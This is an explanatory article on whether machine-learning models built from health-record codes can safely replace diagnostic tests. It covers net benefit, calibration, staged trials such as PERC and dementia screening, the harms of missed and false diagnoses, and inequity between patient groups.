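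When the current practice is to test everyone, Vickers and colleagues recommend expressing net benefit as the number of unnecessary procedures avoided. Here the model spares 8,920 healthy patients the test but misses 80 cases, and each missed case counts as much as about 75 unnecessary tests. The net benefit is equivalent to avoiding about 2,900 unnecessary tests without missing any cases, much less than the 9,000 tests the hospital would stop doing.

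The same calculation for ADNEX uses a threshold of 10%, at which one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary extensive operations. The model put 316 of the 894 women below the threshold, and 20 of them had cancer. Following the model would spare the other 296 women, who had benign tumours, an extensive operation, but the 20 missed cancers offset 180 of these. The net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 116 unnecessary operations, or 13 per 100 women, which is modest for a model with an AUC of 0.91.

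Net benefit is only as reliable as the diagnoses used to calculate it. In the earlier example of selective testing, 80 unflagged patients had the disease, but doctors diagnosed only four of them. Researchers who counted every untested patient as healthy would calculate a net saving of about 8,700 tests instead of 2,900.

A hospital should replace an established test with a model only if the model has the higher expected benefit and the upper confidence limit of its miss rate is below the threshold, because the hospital may not discover a mistake for years. Vickers and colleagues argue that decision-makers should choose the option with the highest expected benefit whether or not the difference is statistically significant, just as a traveller takes the bus route that has been faster on average. That is reasonable for the traveller, who loses only five minutes by choosing wrongly.

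### How often developers check calibration

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues recommend that every study report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the disease. Many studies leave out calibration.

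In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease and found that only 12 (7%) had assessed calibration. Most of the 169 models were meant to detect disease already present, which is the task where a hospital might replace a test with a model.

Reviews of other conditions found higher rates of calibration reporting, though the rates vary widely. *Before Sepsis Strikes* found an explicit calibration analysis in 9 of 45 studies (20%) of sepsis after major abdominal surgery. *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival* found that 70 of 156 reports (45%) on models predicting how well a transplanted kidney will work reported calibration, but only 11 included a calibration slope or intercept. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic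 dissection* found the highest rate, 72.5%, for models of tears in the body's main artery, but very few of those studies included a decision curve analysis.

Developers do not always report a model's calibration, even when they have a large dataset. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* compares models that predict death after heart surgery. One model's developers used data from 227,087 British patients and reported its calibration. Another model's developers used data from 165,640 French patients and reported a decision curve but not calibration.

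Many of the models in these reviews use laboratory results or scans. The review by Hama is closer to test-free detection because its 84 models all learn from diagnosis codes. The performance measures it lists for each study are mostly AUC, precision, recall and similar figures, and none measures calibration. Some studies may have checked calibration even though the review lists no such measure.

When researchers do report calibration, they may give too little detail to judge it. Lu and colleagues write that their model's predictions agreed closely with the observed rates in each tenth of patients, but the main article includes no Brier score, calibration slope or plot. CLDD's scores are not probabilities, so their calibration could not have been checked.

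## Testing the model on new patients and in randomised trials

Researchers can use old records to check that a model ranks patients well, uses no leaked inputs and predicts accurate probabilities. They need new patients to find out how it performs in a working clinic, where codes arrive late, doctors may ignore the scores, and some patients never turn up for their tests. They can run these studies in stages that expose patients to risk only at the end.

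### From a silent run to a randomised trial

In a silent run, the hospital connects the model to its live records and scores patients as they arrive, but the staff treating them don't see the scores, so the model cannot change anyone's care or cause harm. The run mainly tests whether the model gets the same kinds of inputs as it did during development. For example, if codes reach the live system three weeks after a patient goes home, a model trained on complete lists of codes will score recently discharged patients on partial ones. If the model flagged 10% of patients in the old data but flags only 4% in the silent run, something like this has probably gone wrong.

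A silent run is a poor way to count missed cases, because doctors still choose whom to test, which causes verification bias. To count them, researchers need a prospective accuracy study, in which they give the reference test to both flagged and unflagged patients and doctors act on the test result. This is easiest when the test is already routine. In the invented statement of use for diabetes, every patient is due a haemoglobin A1c test, so researchers only need to store each patient's score the week before. If the test is not routine, they can test a random sample of unflagged patients, about 4,000 in the worked example.

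The randomised trial is the only stage at which patients go without the test. Researchers randomly assign unflagged patients to be tested or not, then follow both groups for missed disease. This shows what happens to patients whose disease the model missed, including whether low scores lead doctors to dismiss their symptoms. Researchers should not start the trial until an accuracy study has shown that the upper confidence limit of the miss rate is below the testing threshold.

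CLDD, ZCoR-IPF and Delphi-2M have results from existing records only, and ZeBRA's pilot compared its scores with a short memory test.

### Seven tests for porphyria

A team in Oregon followed up a record-based model for acute hepatic porphyria by testing patients. Acute hepatic porphyria is an inherited disorder in which the body does not properly make haem, the iron-containing part of haemoglobin. The disorder causes attacks of severe abdominal pain along with nerve and psychiatric symptoms, and diagnosis can take 15 years. About one person in 100,000 has a diagnosis and symptoms. The usual test measures porphobilinogen in urine and costs about $70.

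*Detecting rare diseases in electronic health records using machine learning* (Cohen, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2020) used 205,571 records from Oregon Health & Science University. Most belonged to primary care patients, but the team included 5,571 because they mentioned porphyria. The code for the disease appeared in 47 patients' records, but a chart review confirmed only 30 cases. The team trained the model on those 30 as positive cases and labelled everyone else as not having the disease.

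The researchers removed inputs that came from the diagnosis itself, but an early version of the model still relied heavily on cimetidine, an ordinary stomach drug, because the hospital's porphyria specialist prescribed it for the disease. A clinician spotted this when reviewing the inputs the model gave weight to.

The final model had an AUC of 0.775. Its average precision, the mean of the positive predictive values at the cut-offs where each known case appears in the ranking, was 6%, which is 400 times the 0.015% expected from picking patients at random. A reviewer then read the charts of the 100 highest-scoring patients whose records never mentioned porphyria, and judged that four probably needed the urine test and another 18 possibly did. Cohen and colleagues call this "a potentially transformative level of performance", but nobody yet knew whether any of these 22 patients had the disease.

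Hersh, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical study applying machine learning to detect a rare disease*, tried to offer those 22 patients the test for free. Six had died or moved away, and the researchers could not reach a clinician for them. The clinicians of three others thought the test inappropriate. Of the remaining 13 patients, four never replied, one did not return the consent form and one withdrew. The other seven had the test, and all their results were normal.

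Seven normal results reveal little about the model. If each patient really had a 6% chance of disease, all seven would test negative 65% of the time:

$$(1-0.06)^7 = 0.65$$

The result is also compatible with a much better model. If 35% of the selected patients had porphyria, there would be a 5% chance that all seven tested negative, so 35% is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. If the true rate were 6%, the researchers would have had to test 49 patients for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. They would have needed about 154 candidates to get 49 tests if seven out of every 22 took the test, as in this study.

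Hersh and colleagues tested no patients with low scores, so the study doesn't show how many cases the model missed. Measuring this would be nearly impossible because the disease is so rare. Showing that fewer than one in 100,000 unflagged patients had it would take about 300,000 negative tests and cost $21 million. Hospitals don't give this test routinely, so the model's practical use is to suggest extra tests rather than replace existing ones. The study did some good in this way, since seven people with unexplained symptoms had a cheap test that their own clinicians agreed was appropriate.

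### A dementia marker in nine clinics

Researchers have also run randomised trials of record-based scores for dementia. Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues (*Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*, 2025) assigned nine clinics in low-income areas of Indianapolis to three groups. The clinics had 5,325 eligible patients aged 65 or over, none diagnosed with dementia or mild cognitive impairment (a milder loss of memory or thinking).

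In one group of clinics, doctors received a message when a machine-learning model called the Passive Digital Marker indicated from a patient's records that dementia was likely. In another, doctors had the marker and patients also received an invitation to fill in a ten-question form about memory and daily life. The third group provided usual care. The model scored their patients too, but the doctors never saw the results, so those clinics served as a silent run inside the trial.

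| | Usual care | Marker alone | Marker and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,724 | 1,300 | 2,301 |
| New diagnosis within 12 months | 12.4% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| Had tests used in a dementia work-up | 29.0% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| Odds of diagnosis compared with usual care, adjusted | | 0.84 (0.63 to 1.11) | 1.31 (1.05 to 1.64) |

The marker alone made no detectable difference to the odds of a diagnosis. The marker and questionnaire together raised the odds by 31%, although only 21% of patients in the clinics using both completed the questionnaire. Boustani and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire made doctors more willing to trust the marker. However, no group used the questionnaire alone, so the marker may have contributed nothing to the increase. Each group also had only three clinics, and the smallest clinic had 27 eligible patients.

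In this trial, about two and a half more patients had a work-up for each extra diagnosis. The work-ups counted include thyroid and vitamin B12 tests that doctors may have ordered for other reasons. The diagnoses were codes in the record, which nobody checked independently. Boustani and colleagues note that the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, has found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening for cognitive impairment.

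The trial provides a rough test of whether the marker could rule out dementia. In the clinics that used both tools, 1,825 patients did not complete the questionnaire. The marker was negative for 1,162 of them, but 131 of those (11.3%) received a diagnosis within 12 months, which was 45% of all diagnoses among the 1,825. If the clinics had treated a negative marker as a reason not to investigate, they would have turned these 131 patients away. The marker may have missed more cases, because only 34% of the patients with a negative marker had any work-up.

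The trial's protocol, *Digital detection of dementia (D3)*, also included plans to randomise clinics in south Florida, but the published results cover Indianapolis.

### eRADAR and the patients who stayed away

eRADAR is a dementia score based on coded and other structured data in health records, such as age, past strokes and diabetes. Barnes, Karliner and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High-Risk Patients in Primary Care*, report preliminary results from trials at Kaiser Permanente Washington and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They took patients with scores in roughly the top 15%, 3,417 at Kaiser and 1,271 at UCSF. They then randomised the patients' doctors, so that some doctors' patients received an invitation to a "brain health" visit and the others had their usual care.

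Of the patients invited, 29% at Kaiser and 31% at UCSF attended. About half of those who attended had results that suggested dementia or mild cognitive impairment, or about 15% of everyone invited. The other patients, about 70% of those invited, did not attend and remain unassessed. Those who attended may not represent them, because older patients were much less likely to attend than younger ones, and Black and Asian patients were less likely to attend than white patients.

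*Closing the gap in recognizing cognitive impairment* (Lozano, 2026) describes Kaiser's plan to build eRADAR into routine care and quotes one of the researchers as saying that half the people with scores in the top 15% had dementia or mild impairment. The trial showed this only for those who accepted the invitation.

The preliminary results do not compare the number of diagnoses in the two groups, although randomisation makes that comparison possible. ClinicalTrialsFind's *Low-cost Detection of Dementia Using Electronic Health Records Data* lists the UCSF trial as complete in January 2026.

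Neither site assessed people with low scores, but insurance data suggest how many cases this group includes. Barnes, Benjamin and Boscardin (2026), in *Development and validation of machine learning models to predict risk*, refitted the eRADAR approach to claims from 8.4 million people on Medicare. They counted a person as having undiagnosed dementia if a diagnosis appeared in the following year. The top 15% of scores contained 54% of these people, and the top 35% contained nearly 80%. The lower 85% of scores therefore contained 46% of the cases, so people in that group had a bit more than half the average risk. The scores are a sensible way to decide whom to invite for assessment first, but a low score is a weak reason to tell someone that they don't need one.

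### How a trial can show that skipping a test is safe

The dementia researchers were looking for a difference between groups. A trial of skipping a test has to show instead that any difference is too small to matter. An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference does not show this, because it may have had too few patients to detect one.

A non-inferiority trial deals with the problem by fixing a margin in advance, the largest increase in harm that researchers would accept in exchange for fewer tests. If $p_s$ is the share of patients harmed in the group that skips the test, $p_t$ the share in the group that has it, and Δ the margin, skipping the test passes if

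$$(p_s - p_t) + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{n_s} + \frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{n_t}} < \Delta$$

where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of patients in the two groups. The left side is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the extra harm.

Researchers can use the testing threshold to set the trial's margin. In the worked example, testing is worthwhile above a risk of 1.31%, and the test would find 95% of cases, so skipping it is acceptable if this leaves fewer than about 1.25 extra people per 100 with undiagnosed disease. Among patients the model does not flag, 0.89% actually have the disease, so the real excess is about 0.84 per 100. A trial with an 80% chance of passing would need about 3,500 unflagged patients in each group. If everyone has a definitive examination at the end, researchers would expect to find 31 undiagnosed cases among those who skipped the test and one or two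 among those who had it.

That last condition is expensive, so researchers may prefer to wait for missed cases to cause symptoms. The follow-up then has to be long enough for most of them to do so. If only one missed case in ten causes symptoms within a year, about 0.09% of the group that skipped the test would have symptoms by then, and the model would pass easily. But a model that flagged nobody would also pass, because 2% of its patients would be ill and only 0.2% would have symptoms. Almost any model would pass a trial of skipping tests for diabetes or early dementia if the trial had a one-year follow-up and no final examination.

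Doctors who ignore the trial's instructions cause a similar problem. If they test half of the patients who were supposed to skip the test, the difference between the groups halves. A model with a true miss rate of 1.8%, well above the threshold, would then appear to have a rate of 0.9%. This dilution is a cautious error in most trials because it makes a treatment look less effective, but in a non-inferiority trial it makes an unsafe policy look safe. Researchers therefore also need to analyse the patients who actually went without the test.

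### Sparing patients an ankle X-ray or a lung scan

Doctors already use simple rules to decide when to skip some tests, and the evidence behind those rules came in the same stages. Ian Stiell and colleagues in Ottawa published the first version of the Ottawa ankle rules in 1992, after studying 750 adults with ankle injuries. Under the rules, a patient with pain near the ankle bones needs an X-ray only if certain points on those bones are tender or the patient can't take four steps. They then refined the rules on 1,032 new patients and tested the final version on another 453. It identified all 50 ankle fractures and all 19 midfoot fractures. With only 50 ankle fractures, the sensitivity for them could still have been as low as 93%.

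In 2003, Lucas Bachmann and colleagues pooled 27 studies with 15,581 patients. They estimated that if 15% of patients have a fracture, fewer than 1.4% of those the rules clear have one.

The PERC rule (Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria) does the same for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill. Doctors usually look for one with a blood test called D-dimer and, if that is raised, a CT scan, which involves radiation and an injected dye. As *Recent advances in understanding, diagnosing and treating venous thrombosis* explains, a doctor first judges that a clot is unlikely. The patient can then go without either test if none of eight things applies:

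- age over 50
- a heart rate over 100
- blood oxygen below 95%
- swelling in one leg
- coughing up blood
- recent surgery or injury
- a previous clot
- oestrogen treatment

*How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* traces the rule's development by Jeffrey Kline's team in the United States. They derived it from 3,148 patients and validated it on 1,427 whom doctors thought unlikely to have a clot. Of these 1,427 patients, 8% had one. The rule's miss rate was 1.4%, with a confidence interval from 0.4% to 3.2%. The miss rate was below the testing threshold of about 1.8% that the team had calculated using Pauker and Kassirer's method, but the upper limit of the interval was above it. Their later study of 8,138 patients gave a miss rate of 1.0% and an upper limit of 1.6%, both below the threshold.

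Many doctors still hesitated to use the PERC rule. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) set out a plan for a randomised trial called PROPER. Fourteen French emergency departments each used the rule for one period and their normal tests for another, in random order. The non-inferiority margin was 1.5 percentage points for clots found within three months.

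The results appeared in *JAMA* in 2018. Doctors later found a clot in one of the 962 patients in the PERC periods and in none of the 954 in the normal periods. The upper confidence limit of the difference was 0.8 percentage points, well below the margin. In the PERC periods, 13% of patients had a CT scan, compared with 23% in the normal periods.

At the first visit, doctors found 14 clots in the periods when they used the PERC rule and 26 in the periods of usual care. If patients in both were equally likely to have a clot, the rule missed about 12, only one of which caused trouble within three months. Chance could explain part of the gap, but some of the other clots were probably small and dissolved on their own. An accuracy study would have counted these as misses without measuring whether they harmed patients, as a trial does.

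The margin of 1.5 percentage points was generous, however. *MOdified DIagnostic strateGy to safely ruLe-out pulmonary embolism In the emergency depArtment*, the protocol for a later French trial, puts the rate of missed clots in current practice below 1%, so an increase of 1.5 points would more than double it. The PROPER percentages also include patients who answered yes to one of the eight questions and had the usual tests, so any harm from skipping tests is averaged over a larger group than the patients who skipped them.

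| | Ottawa ankle rules | PERC rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test spared | X-ray | D-dimer blood test and CT scan |
| Patients in the derivation study | 750 | 3,148 |
| Patients in validation studies | 1,032, then 453 | 1,427, then 8,138 |
| Trial in practice | 12,777 adults at eight hospitals, before and after the rules came in | 1,916 patients in 14 emergency departments, randomised by period |
| Share of patients who had the test | Ankle X-rays fell from 83% to 61% | CT scans fell from 23% to 13% |
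| Miss rate among patients the rule clears | Below 1.4% | 1.0% to 1.4% |

### What changes when a model reads codes

A doctor using the PERC rule asks the patient about previous clots and measures their heart rate during the visit, whereas a code-based model has only the data recorded at earlier visits.

The PERC rule also relies on a doctor who has already examined the patient. It has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 22%. If 8% of patients have a clot, the rule misses one in 1.2% of the patients it clears, which is below Kline's threshold of 1.8%. That figure rises to 2.3% if 15% of patients have a clot, and to 5.5% if 30% do. The rule is safe only because doctors don't use it on patients they are worried about. A model that scores every patient automatically lacks this safeguard unless the hospital adds one, for example by letting any doctor who suspects a clot order the test regardless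 of the score.

Both rules catch nearly every case but lead to many unnecessary tests. ZCoR-IPF and ZeBRA, by contrast, use cut-offs that keep false alarms low but miss many cases. To spare patients tests, developers would have to choose a much lower cut-off and then find out how many patients fell below it.

A missed ankle fracture keeps hurting, and a dangerous lung clot that is missed usually becomes obvious within three months. Trials like PROPER were possible because missed cases become apparent this quickly, but most diseases that code-based models look for take much longer to do so.

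The PERC rule has had the same eight questions since 2004, so each new study adds to the evidence for the same rule. But developers retrain diagnostic models, and the data the models use changes when hospitals change their coding. A trial result applies to the version tested, which the hospital may no longer be using by the end of a five-year follow-up.

A model might still reduce testing in patients who already have symptoms. *Recent advances in understanding, diagnosing and treating venous thrombosis* cites a study in which a machine-learning algorithm could have saved up to 54% of patients with suspected leg clots an ultrasound scan, with a false-negative rate below 1%. But these patients did not actually skip the scan because of the algorithm.

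### Alerts against repeat blood tests

Most randomised trials of software that prompts doctors to order fewer tests have dealt with tests the patient has already had. Hospitals often repeat blood counts every morning whether or not anything has changed. *SmartAlert* (Liang, 2025) describes a machine-learning model at Stanford that predicts whether a patient's next blood count will be stable. If the model predicts that it will, an alert suggests stopping the repeat tests.

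The randomised pilot covered 9,270 admissions in eight hospital units. The model ran for every patient, but doctors saw the alert for only some of them. Over the next 52 hours, patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts if their doctors saw the alert and 1.82 if they did not, a reduction of 15%. Early results had suggested a larger effect, with 47% of patients having another count within 28 hours when doctors saw the alert and 66% when they did not. Doctors who dismissed the alert most often said that the test was medically necessary, for instance because of an upcoming procedure or a drug that affects the blood.

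Safety outcomes were no worse with the alert. However, they were secondary outcomes, and the main outcome was the number of tests, so the pilot is only modestly reassuring about rare harms such as a missed internal bleed.

A much simpler alert had a bigger effect at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* (Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested an alert triggered by a fixed rule instead of a model. When a doctor began to order a haemoglobin A1c test for an inpatient who had already had one within 30 days, software randomly assigned the patient to the alert or to no alert. The alert showed the doctor the earlier result and a note that repeating the test so soon is generally not recommended. Doctors went on to order the test for 18 of 172 patients (10%) with the alert and 104 of 161 (65%) without it.

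The trial counted only orders, so it did not measure harm. Harm is unlikely in this case, because haemoglobin A1c seldom changes much within 30 days. One doctor overrode the alert because the patient had received a pancreas transplant, which is a good reason to expect a change.

*Shall we repeat?* (Shuchami, Lazebnik and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, trained on existing records, that predicts when an emergency department needs to repeat blood tests that a community clinic did on a child hours earlier.

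In all three projects, the doctor has a recent result to fall back on. If a patient skips a first test because a model has inferred the diagnosis, the doctor has no such result, so success in replacing repeat tests is weak evidence that a model can replace first tests.

The UCLA software could still help with that question. Installing it and running the first trial took about 340 hours of staff time, and the software enrols patients when a doctor orders a test, which is when a model would have to intervene. A hospital could use it to randomise low-scoring patients whose doctors order a routine haemoglobin A1c, with half having the test and half skipping it. Researchers would have to call both groups back for a test a year later, because the records would include only cases that someone had looked for.

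## Missed and false diagnoses after tests are dropped

A randomised trial can show that skipping a test is safe for the patients who took part, for as long as researchers followed them. A hospital that then stops testing has to deal with the model's mistakes for years. In the worked example of 10,000 patients, 80 sick patients go untested and the model flags 880 people who don't have the disease.

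### A patient wrongly left untested

Suppose one of the 80 is a 52-year-old man with undiagnosed diabetes and few codes in his record. His score is low, so he skips his haemoglobin A1c test. When the model scores him again a year later, he gets much the same score and skips the test again unless something new has entered his record. A repeat blood test, by contrast, would have a fair chance of detecting diabetes that the first one missed. If he sees another doctor about tiredness, that doctor finds no recent blood result and may look for some other cause because of a note saying "low risk of diabetes".

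Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured how long people in this position can wait. They used blood tests that 186,449 participants had when they joined UK Biobank. Doctors had not ordered these tests and generally never saw the results.

| Value beyond the diagnostic threshold on joining | No diagnosis or treatment on record | Of these, share with one recorded within five years |
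|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin A1c (diabetes) | 19% | 81% |
| Kidney function, by two blood markers | 32% | 55% |
| Haemoglobin (anaemia) | 62% | 31% |

For poor kidney function, only 19% had a diagnosis on record after one year.

Some of these people lost little by waiting. Of those in the anaemia group who still had no diagnosis when the project measured them again a few years later, only 26% were still below the threshold. An abnormal test result also doesn't always lead to a diagnosis. Within a year of a first abnormal result in general practice, 81% of the diabetes group had a recorded diagnosis, but only 37% of the kidney group and 38% of the anaemia group did. Dropping a test that doctors often fail to act on harms patients less than dropping one that leads to treatment.

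Delayed diagnosis does more damage when a treatment can stop the disease. In transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, a misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle, and drugs can now halt the disease's progress. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* (Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which 42% of patients were diagnosed more than four years after their heart symptoms began.

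Those delays happened while doctors were free to order any test. *Unveiling the hidden burden* estimates that ordinary care also left 22% of diabetes cases in England undiagnosed in 2019. The harm from a model is therefore the number of missed cases it adds to those already missed in current practice. Where everyone already gets a routine test, nearly all 80 missed cases in the worked example are additional.

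### What else a test result provides

Even a correct inferred diagnosis leaves out most of what a doctor would learn from the test, including how severe the disease is. Two people with diabetes may have haemoglobin A1c values of 50 and 110 mmol/mol, and the second needs treatment much more urgently. Doctors respond to severity. In Jeong and colleagues' study, 23% of people whose haemoglobin was just below the anaemia threshold had a diagnosis within five years, compared with 54% of those at least 2 g/dL below it.

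A test result is also a baseline for later ones. A kidney filtration rate of 55 is below normal, but it is more worrying if last year's rate was 85 than if it was 56. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease only when the abnormality has lasted at least three months, so a patient without earlier results has to wait for a second test. Scans also show how far a cancer has spread, which largely determines whether surgery is possible.

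Scans also reveal things nobody was looking for. In a 2018 review in the *BMJ*, Jack O'Sullivan and colleagues estimated that about 45% of chest CT scans show an incidental finding. Most are harmless and some lead to pointless further tests, so patients who skip a scan avoid a good deal of worry but occasionally miss an early cancer diagnosis.

### A patient wrongly given a diagnosis

If every flagged patient has the reference test, the 880 false alarms lead to 880 tests and some anxiety. The harm is greater if a doctor accepts the inferred diagnosis and starts treatment.

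Diagnosing asthma without testing can lead to false diagnoses. In a 2017 *JAMA* study, Shawn Aaron and colleagues re-examined 613 Canadian adults whom a doctor had diagnosed with asthma, and ruled out current asthma in 203 of them (33%). Only 44% of those 203 had had an airflow test at first diagnosis, compared with 56% of the people whose asthma was confirmed. Some of the 203 may once have had asthma and recovered. But 12 people had a serious heart or lung condition that a doctor had mistaken for asthma, which delayed the correct diagnosis.

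A false diagnosis can stay in a record for decades. Life and disability insurers in many countries ask for medical records and may charge more or refuse cover because of a diagnosis. In American health insurance, private insurers can gain from a false diagnosis, because Medicare pays them more for members with more diagnoses. In 2024, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that these insurers received $7.5 billion for 2023 for diagnoses that appeared only in health risk assessments and related chart reviews. Because no other record that year showed care for them, either the diagnoses were wrong or the patients went untreated.

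Health records currently omit diagnoses more often than they include false ones. *Risk scores built on diagnosis codes alone stopped predicting death* (Talby, 2026) describes a study of 1,596 American veterans with prostate cancer. Their problem lists (the lists of diagnoses in their records) included only 46% of the diabetes cases and 8% of the heart attacks that researchers found in the clinical notes, but few of the listed conditions were wrong. Talby's company sells software that reads such notes. Other codes, such as the pancreatic cancer codes in Placido and colleagues' study, are much less reliable.

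Inferred diagnoses could add more false codes. *A data and knowledge cross-level fusion-driven learning framework for detecting missing diagnosis* describes a model, tested at six Chinese hospitals, that proposes diagnoses missing from discharge lists. It proposed at least one for 37.8% of records, and adding them would have moved 9.0% of records into a different payment group. Many of these may be real omissions. But under American coding rules, a clinician's statement is enough to support a code, so if a busy doctor accepts a wrong suggestion, the coder can record it without further evidence.

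### Patients with little care

People who rarely see a doctor are the most likely to have a diagnosis missed, because a model that relies on diagnosis codes can't easily distinguish a healthy person from one who hasn't been examined. In the study of veterans, 55% of the men with no relevant condition on their problem lists died of causes other than prostate cancer within ten years, about the same as the 58% among men with the highest scores for other illnesses.

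Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 patients in the worked example get little care, and the disease is as common among them as among the others.

| | Little care | Regular care | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Have the disease | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Flagged and have the disease | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 1,900 | 7,100 | 9,000 |
| Missed cases | 28 | 52 | 80 |
| Miss rate | 1.47% | 0.73% | 0.89% |

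The overall miss rate is below the 1.31% testing threshold, but the rate among people with little care is above it. A hospital that checked only the overall rate would withhold a worthwhile test from 1,900 people.

*Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared the illnesses people reported with their health records, using 134,513 participants in All of Us, the American research programme. More than half said that in the past year they had delayed care or worried about affording it. For 29 of 37 conditions, these participants were more likely than the others to report an illness missing from their records.

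The researchers then trained a model to predict new diabetes diagnoses over two years. It found 66% of the cases among people with no access problems, 58% among those who struggled to afford care and 57% among those who had delayed it. The AUC did not differ significantly between the groups, so a study that reported only the AUC would have missed the gap. There were only about 310 new cases, so the gap is less certain than the paper's narrow confidence intervals suggest. The true gap could also be wider, because the study counted only recorded diagnoses and so left out people with poor access whose diabetes was undiagnosed.

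Adding self-reported illnesses raised the model's sensitivity from 58% to 69% for people who struggled to afford care. A short questionnaire would cost far less than a scan, but people who rarely see a doctor may not know what illnesses they have.

### Studies that compare groups

Jeong and colleagues show how much the training data can matter. They trained one model on recorded diagnoses and another on UK Biobank blood results, and had each choose 10% of the undiagnosed participants for testing. Among undiagnosed non-white participants with blood results in the diabetes range, the model trained on diagnoses chose 32% and the model trained on blood results chose 89%. There was no difference among white participants.

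The second model achieved this by selecting 74% of non-white participants without a diagnosis, and about 3% of those selected had a value in the diabetes range. That may still be reasonable for a cheap test. Part of the difference may also come from the test, since haemoglobin A1c tends to be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

For anaemia the inequality was reversed. Non-white participants with undiagnosed low haemoglobin were 14 percentage points more likely than white participants to be diagnosed within five years, and people in the most deprived fifth were 11 points more likely than those in the least deprived. Differences in severity did not explain this. A hospital therefore can't assume that the disadvantaged group is always undertested, and has to measure the inequality separately for each disease.

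Other comparisons between patient groups are just as mixed. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review of research on low-income Americans, describes asthma models whose error rate was 35% higher for the poorest quarter of children. Relevant records were missing for 41% of those children and 24% of the better-off ones. The same review describes a model of social risk with no meaningful difference between racial and ethnic groups. In *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, the AUC was 0.82 for Black patients and 0.85 for white patients. This gap was smaller than that between patients aged 50 to 64 (0.86) and those over 65 (0.82).

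*Bloodwork-free Early Screening for Alzheimer's Disease via Comorbid Pattern Recognition* reports that ZeBRA performed consistently across age, sex, race and ethnicity. That result covers only diagnosed dementia, so the model could still miss more undiagnosed cases in one group than in another.

Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, tried to correct for underdiagnosis. Using UCLA records, they treated patients without an Alzheimer's code as unknown instead of healthy. They then gave some of these patients provisional labels until the rate of Alzheimer's in each ethnic group approached the rate found in population studies, and chose a separate cut-off for each group. Sensitivity was 77% to 81% across the four groups, compared with 39% to 53% for ordinary models.

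This is a large improvement, but much of the equality comes from how the researchers set the labels and cut-offs. They checked the results against related codes and drugs, without examining any patients. The model classified about 19% of East Asian patients as having Alzheimer's, although the population rate the researchers cite is 7.4%. Hospital patients may well be sicker than the general population, but doctors would need to examine some of them before anyone relied on the 19% figure. Genetic risk scores gave some independent support, since they were higher among people the model flagged in three of the four groups, the exception being African American patients.

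Hourmozdi and colleagues compared four existing models for cardiac amyloidosis on 176 patients with the disease and 3,192 others with heart failure. The one based only on diagnosis codes had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing, and missed 66% of cases. The other three used ultrasound of the heart and were more accurate. Two of them analyzed the images and had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.92, and the third was a simple score based on ultrasound measurements. All three met the study's criterion for missing a similar share of cases among Black patients.

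*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) offers one explanation for why results vary so much. Developers often label untested patients as healthy, and doctors test some groups less than others. The researchers proved that this does not make a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another if the groups have the same recorded characteristics and the same risks. The same is true if the characteristics differ but doctors undertest only the lower-risk group. The danger is greatest when the undertested group is at higher risk. These results concern ranking, and even where they hold, labelling sick people as healthy makes the predicted risks too low.

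Researchers can correct a model's predicted risks if they know how often each group has been tested. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, did this for chronic kidney disease in British records. People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of getting a urine test for kidney damage within six months as people without diabetes, whose kidney disease therefore went unnoticed more often. The researchers assumed that the disease passes from an early to a late stage at the same rate in everyone, and that doctors find late disease equally well in both groups. If one group's cases are found mostly at the late stage, the model estimates that many of its early cases went undetected.

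Among people without diabetes, the observed number of cases was 1.55 times the number the standard model predicted. The correction brought the ratio to 1.01. This result is weaker evidence than testing people would provide, because the observed number includes cases that the correction method itself estimated. The method also needs many test results, which a hospital stops collecting once it drops the test.

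### How missed cases make a model look better

Suppose the hospital in the worked example tests only the 1,000 flagged patients. Of the 80 missed cases, 20 cause symptoms within a year and doctors diagnose them. The other 60 have no diagnosis code, so the developers count them as healthy when they collect new data. The miss rate appears to be 20 in 9,000 unflagged patients, or 0.22%, but the true rate is 80 in 9,000, or 0.89%.

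In the second year, the hospital changes its coding and the model finds only 100 of the 200 cases. Doctors have also come to trust low scores and investigate symptoms less often, so they discover only 10 of the 100 missed cases.

| | Year 1, true | Year 1, in the records | Year 2, true | Year 2, in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases among 1,000 flagged patients | 120 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Cases among 9,000 others | 80 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
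| Sensitivity | 60% | 86% | 50% | 91% |
| Miss rate | 0.89% | 0.22% | 1.11% | 0.11% |

The model has become worse, and every figure for missed disease that the hospital can calculate from its records has improved.

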